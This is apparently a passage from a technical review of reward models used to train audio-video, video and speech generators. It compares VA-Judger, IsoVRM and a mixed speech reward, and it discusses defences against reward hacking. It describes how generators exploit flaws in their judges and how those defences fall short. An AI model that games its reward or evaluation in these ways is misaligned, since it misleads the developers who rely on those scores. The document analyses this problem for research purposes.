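VA-Judger clearly improves on the model it started from, but its lead over the metrics is less complete than Huang and colleagues suggest. CLAP, which isn't among the seven metrics in the ensembles, did slightly better than VA-Judger on unfamiliar generators, perhaps because the commercial generators differ mostly in whether they produce the requested sounds at all. CLAP was close to chance everywhere else.

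It is also unclear how VA-Judger compares with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark results don't include Gemini. Gemini's pilot figures come from other, small sets of pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with VA-Judger's 76% and 66%.

Audiobox's production-quality score favoured the clip people preferred in only 36.2% of the pairs from unfamiliar generators. On clips like these, selecting for cleaner sound would usually mean selecting the clip people liked less. A generator trained on sound quality alone could exploit this kind of error, although the result doesn't demonstrate reward hacking in audio, for which there is much less direct evidence than for video.

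### Training LTX-2 with VA-Judger

Huang and colleagues then kept OmniNFT's training method but replaced its rewards with scores from VA-Judger. For each prompt, LTX-2 made eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs. Each clip's scores were averages over its seven comparisons. The audio branch learned from the audio-quality score and the video branch from the video-quality score. Both branches also learned from the average of the other three scores.

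Twenty adults compared the results on 200 prompts, choosing the best of three versions each time.

| Measure | LTX-2 | Trained with OmniNFT's rewards | Trained with VA-Judger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best by viewers | 10.1% | 27.6% | 62.3% |
| Visual quality (VideoAlign) | 2.25 | 3.73 | 3.94 |
| Match between text and video (CLIP) | 0.303 | 0.298 | 0.326 |
| Match between sound and picture (ImageBind) | 0.091 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
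| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.430 | 0.226 | 0.592 |

The viewers' large preference is the most important result here because it came from people rather than from the reward. It also shows that a judge with only 66% accuracy on hard pairs can be useful in training. As with machine-made labels, random mistakes largely cancel over seven comparisons per clip and thousands of prompts, but consistent mistakes don't. Pairwise accuracy counts both kinds the same way, so it can understate either a judge's usefulness or its danger.

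OmniNFT's rewards also worked better than their accuracy would suggest. Viewers chose the version of LTX-2 trained on them almost three times as often as the untrained one. Huang and colleagues say that the trained version's low DeSync is consistent with reward hacking, since DeSync was one of its rewards. They may be right about DeSync, but training on the separate scores evidently didn't make the videos worse overall.

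It is harder to explain why LTX-2's DeSync score is worse after training with VA-Judger than before any training. Direct optimisation explains only OmniNFT's good score. Training LTX-2 with the original Qwen3-Omni as the judge improved DeSync to 0.335, so the problem seems to come from VA-Judger's preferences. DeSync may be a poor guide, since other measures that combine sound and picture improved and it agreed with people on only 49.2% of the hard pairs. Or the timing may have got worse, and viewers may have preferred the clips anyway because they were better in other ways. Asking viewers separately about timing would have helped to settle this.

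### A generator trained with IsoVRM

VA-Judger depends on thousands of human comparisons. Li and colleagues tested whether their IsoVRM judges, which learned from deliberately damaged videos, could train a generator of silent video. They fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open generator, three times with GRPO, using a different judge each time. Raters then compared the three versions in pairs on 80 prompts, and the team repeated all the comparisons three times.

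| Judge used in training | VBench-2.0 | Human comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | – |
| VideoReward (human labels) | 49.0 | 43.3% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 (edited pairs) | 49.8 | 55.4% |
| IsoVRM-VR (both) | 51.5 | 51.2% |

The generator trained with IsoVRM-VR has the highest VBench-2.0 score, but raters slightly preferred the one trained with IsoVRM-Q2. In direct comparisons, the IsoVRM-VR version beat the VideoReward version 57.1% of the time. Repeated judgements of the same comparison agreed only 59.4% of the time on average across the study, so it is borderline whether chance could explain that lead.

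The 2.5-point lead on VBench-2.0 is fragile as well. The benchmark averages 18 qualities with equal weight, and one of them, whether a scene stays consistent from different viewpoints, rose from 33.4 with VideoReward to 70.0 with IsoVRM-VR. Without it, the lead falls to 0.6 points. Without diversity as well, VideoReward comes out ahead by 0.4. (The paper's text says that removing the first quality alone reverses the result, but its own scores don't bear that out.)

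The generator's score for showing motions in the requested order fell from 19.9 to 13.8 after training with IsoVRM-VR, even though IsoVRM-VR is much better than VideoReward at detecting events in the wrong order. After training with VideoReward, the score fell only to 17.1. These differences could be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that a generator will learn whatever its reward model can detect. If the generator rarely makes clips with events out of order, the reward model's ability to detect them has little effect on training.

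The results support the more modest conclusion that a judge trained without human preference labels was at least roughly as good for this purpose as one trained on 182,000 annotated pairs. Training without those labels saves considerable annotation work.

### Mixed rewards for spoken requests

Speech models that answer in text can use rewards that are harder to exploit, because some answers can be checked. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, trained models to respond to spoken requests as well as a text model responds to typed ones. They synthesised four recordings of each request, varying the speaker, accent, background noise and hesitations, and sampled four answers to each recording. GRPO compared all 16 answers. The reward is

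R = 0.35 · preference + 0.30 · correctness + 0.25 · consistency + 0.10 · reasoning.

These are the starting weights, which the researchers adjusted for different tasks. A language model supplies the preference score by comparing the answer with a reference. The correctness score comes from checks such as whether the answer matches exactly and follows the required format. The consistency score measures whether the model's answers have the same substance for every recording of a request, and the last term rewards reasoning only when it helps. The reward never scores a generated voice, so it provides no evidence about reward hacking in synthetic speech.

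To test the reward, three annotators judged 1,000 examples that weren't used in training.

| Reward | Correlation with experts | Picks the experts' winner | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge only | 0.56 | 68.4% | 0.31 |
| Judge with length control | 0.61 | 71.5% | 0.12 |
| Judge with correctness checks | 0.66 | 75.2% | 0.14 |
| Full mixture | 0.71 | 78.6% | 0.08 |

Adding correctness checks and consistency made the reward agree more closely with the experts. Most of the reduction in length bias came from length control, which any developer could easily apply.

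Liu and Liu argue that this makes judge overfitting a less likely explanation of their gains. The audit supports that somewhat, but it measures agreement on a fixed set of answers, and training could still lead the model to answers on which the reward and the experts disagree. A stronger check would have experts compare the model's answers before and after training, as listeners did for Meta's speech model trained with GSRM. The main instruction-following results instead come from a language-model judge, and the training reward also includes one.

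### Defences and what they leave open

Using several judges is the most obvious defence, since an output that one scores too highly may not score well with another. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this only partly works for images. Quite different rewards all led to images with visible artefacts, and averaging judges' scores doesn't help if they all miss the same fault. The paper therefore adds a small judge trained specifically to penalise artefacts, which made images more realistic in several training set-ups. The motion-aware judge for video editing similarly targets suppressed or altered motion. It agreed with people on 87% of comparisons involving that fault, against 23% for an existing motion-quality score, and using it kept movement near its original level. Both judges target faults that researchers had already found, and training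 against them may well produce new ones.

Scoring dimensions separately makes hacking easier to notice, because a developer can see sound quality rise while the match to the prompt falls. But the individual scores can still be unreliable. GraftOOD's result on motion quality shows that training can exploit a single dimension, and VA-Judger's dimensions may partly repeat its overall verdict.

Comparing candidates in pairs keeps GRPO from exaggerating tiny score differences. In *Pref-GRPO*, replacing individual scores with pairwise preferences prevented the visible collapse during long training. However, the generator still learns the pairwise judge's consistent errors.

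Other defences penalise the generator for departing from a reference model or update the judge as the generator changes. *SHIFT* (2026) lists both among existing methods. How tightly a penalty constrains the generator depends on how it is set up. Li and colleagues' runs, for instance, update the reference every 10 steps, which slows the generator's drift but doesn't cap the total. CoRe's anchor prevented the rapid collapse but still allowed most of the motion to disappear. Updating the judge addresses the cause more directly, but requires new evidence about what is good. Human labels for each round are expensive, and training the judge to tell generated videos from real ones teaches it to assess realism, not whether a clip shows what the user asked for.

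Human comparison of the trained generator is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on another automatic score. However, an overall preference can hide a decline in one quality, as it may have with VA-Judger's timing, and none of VA-Judger's five dimensions covers harmful content. Each comparison also covers only one point in training. Li and colleagues' raters saw generators after 300 steps, whereas HPSv2's images collapsed at about step 160 and CoRe's videos were still getting worse at step 1,000. Developers would learn more by having people compare several checkpoints, with separate questions about movement and timing. They could then stop training when the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer checkpoint.
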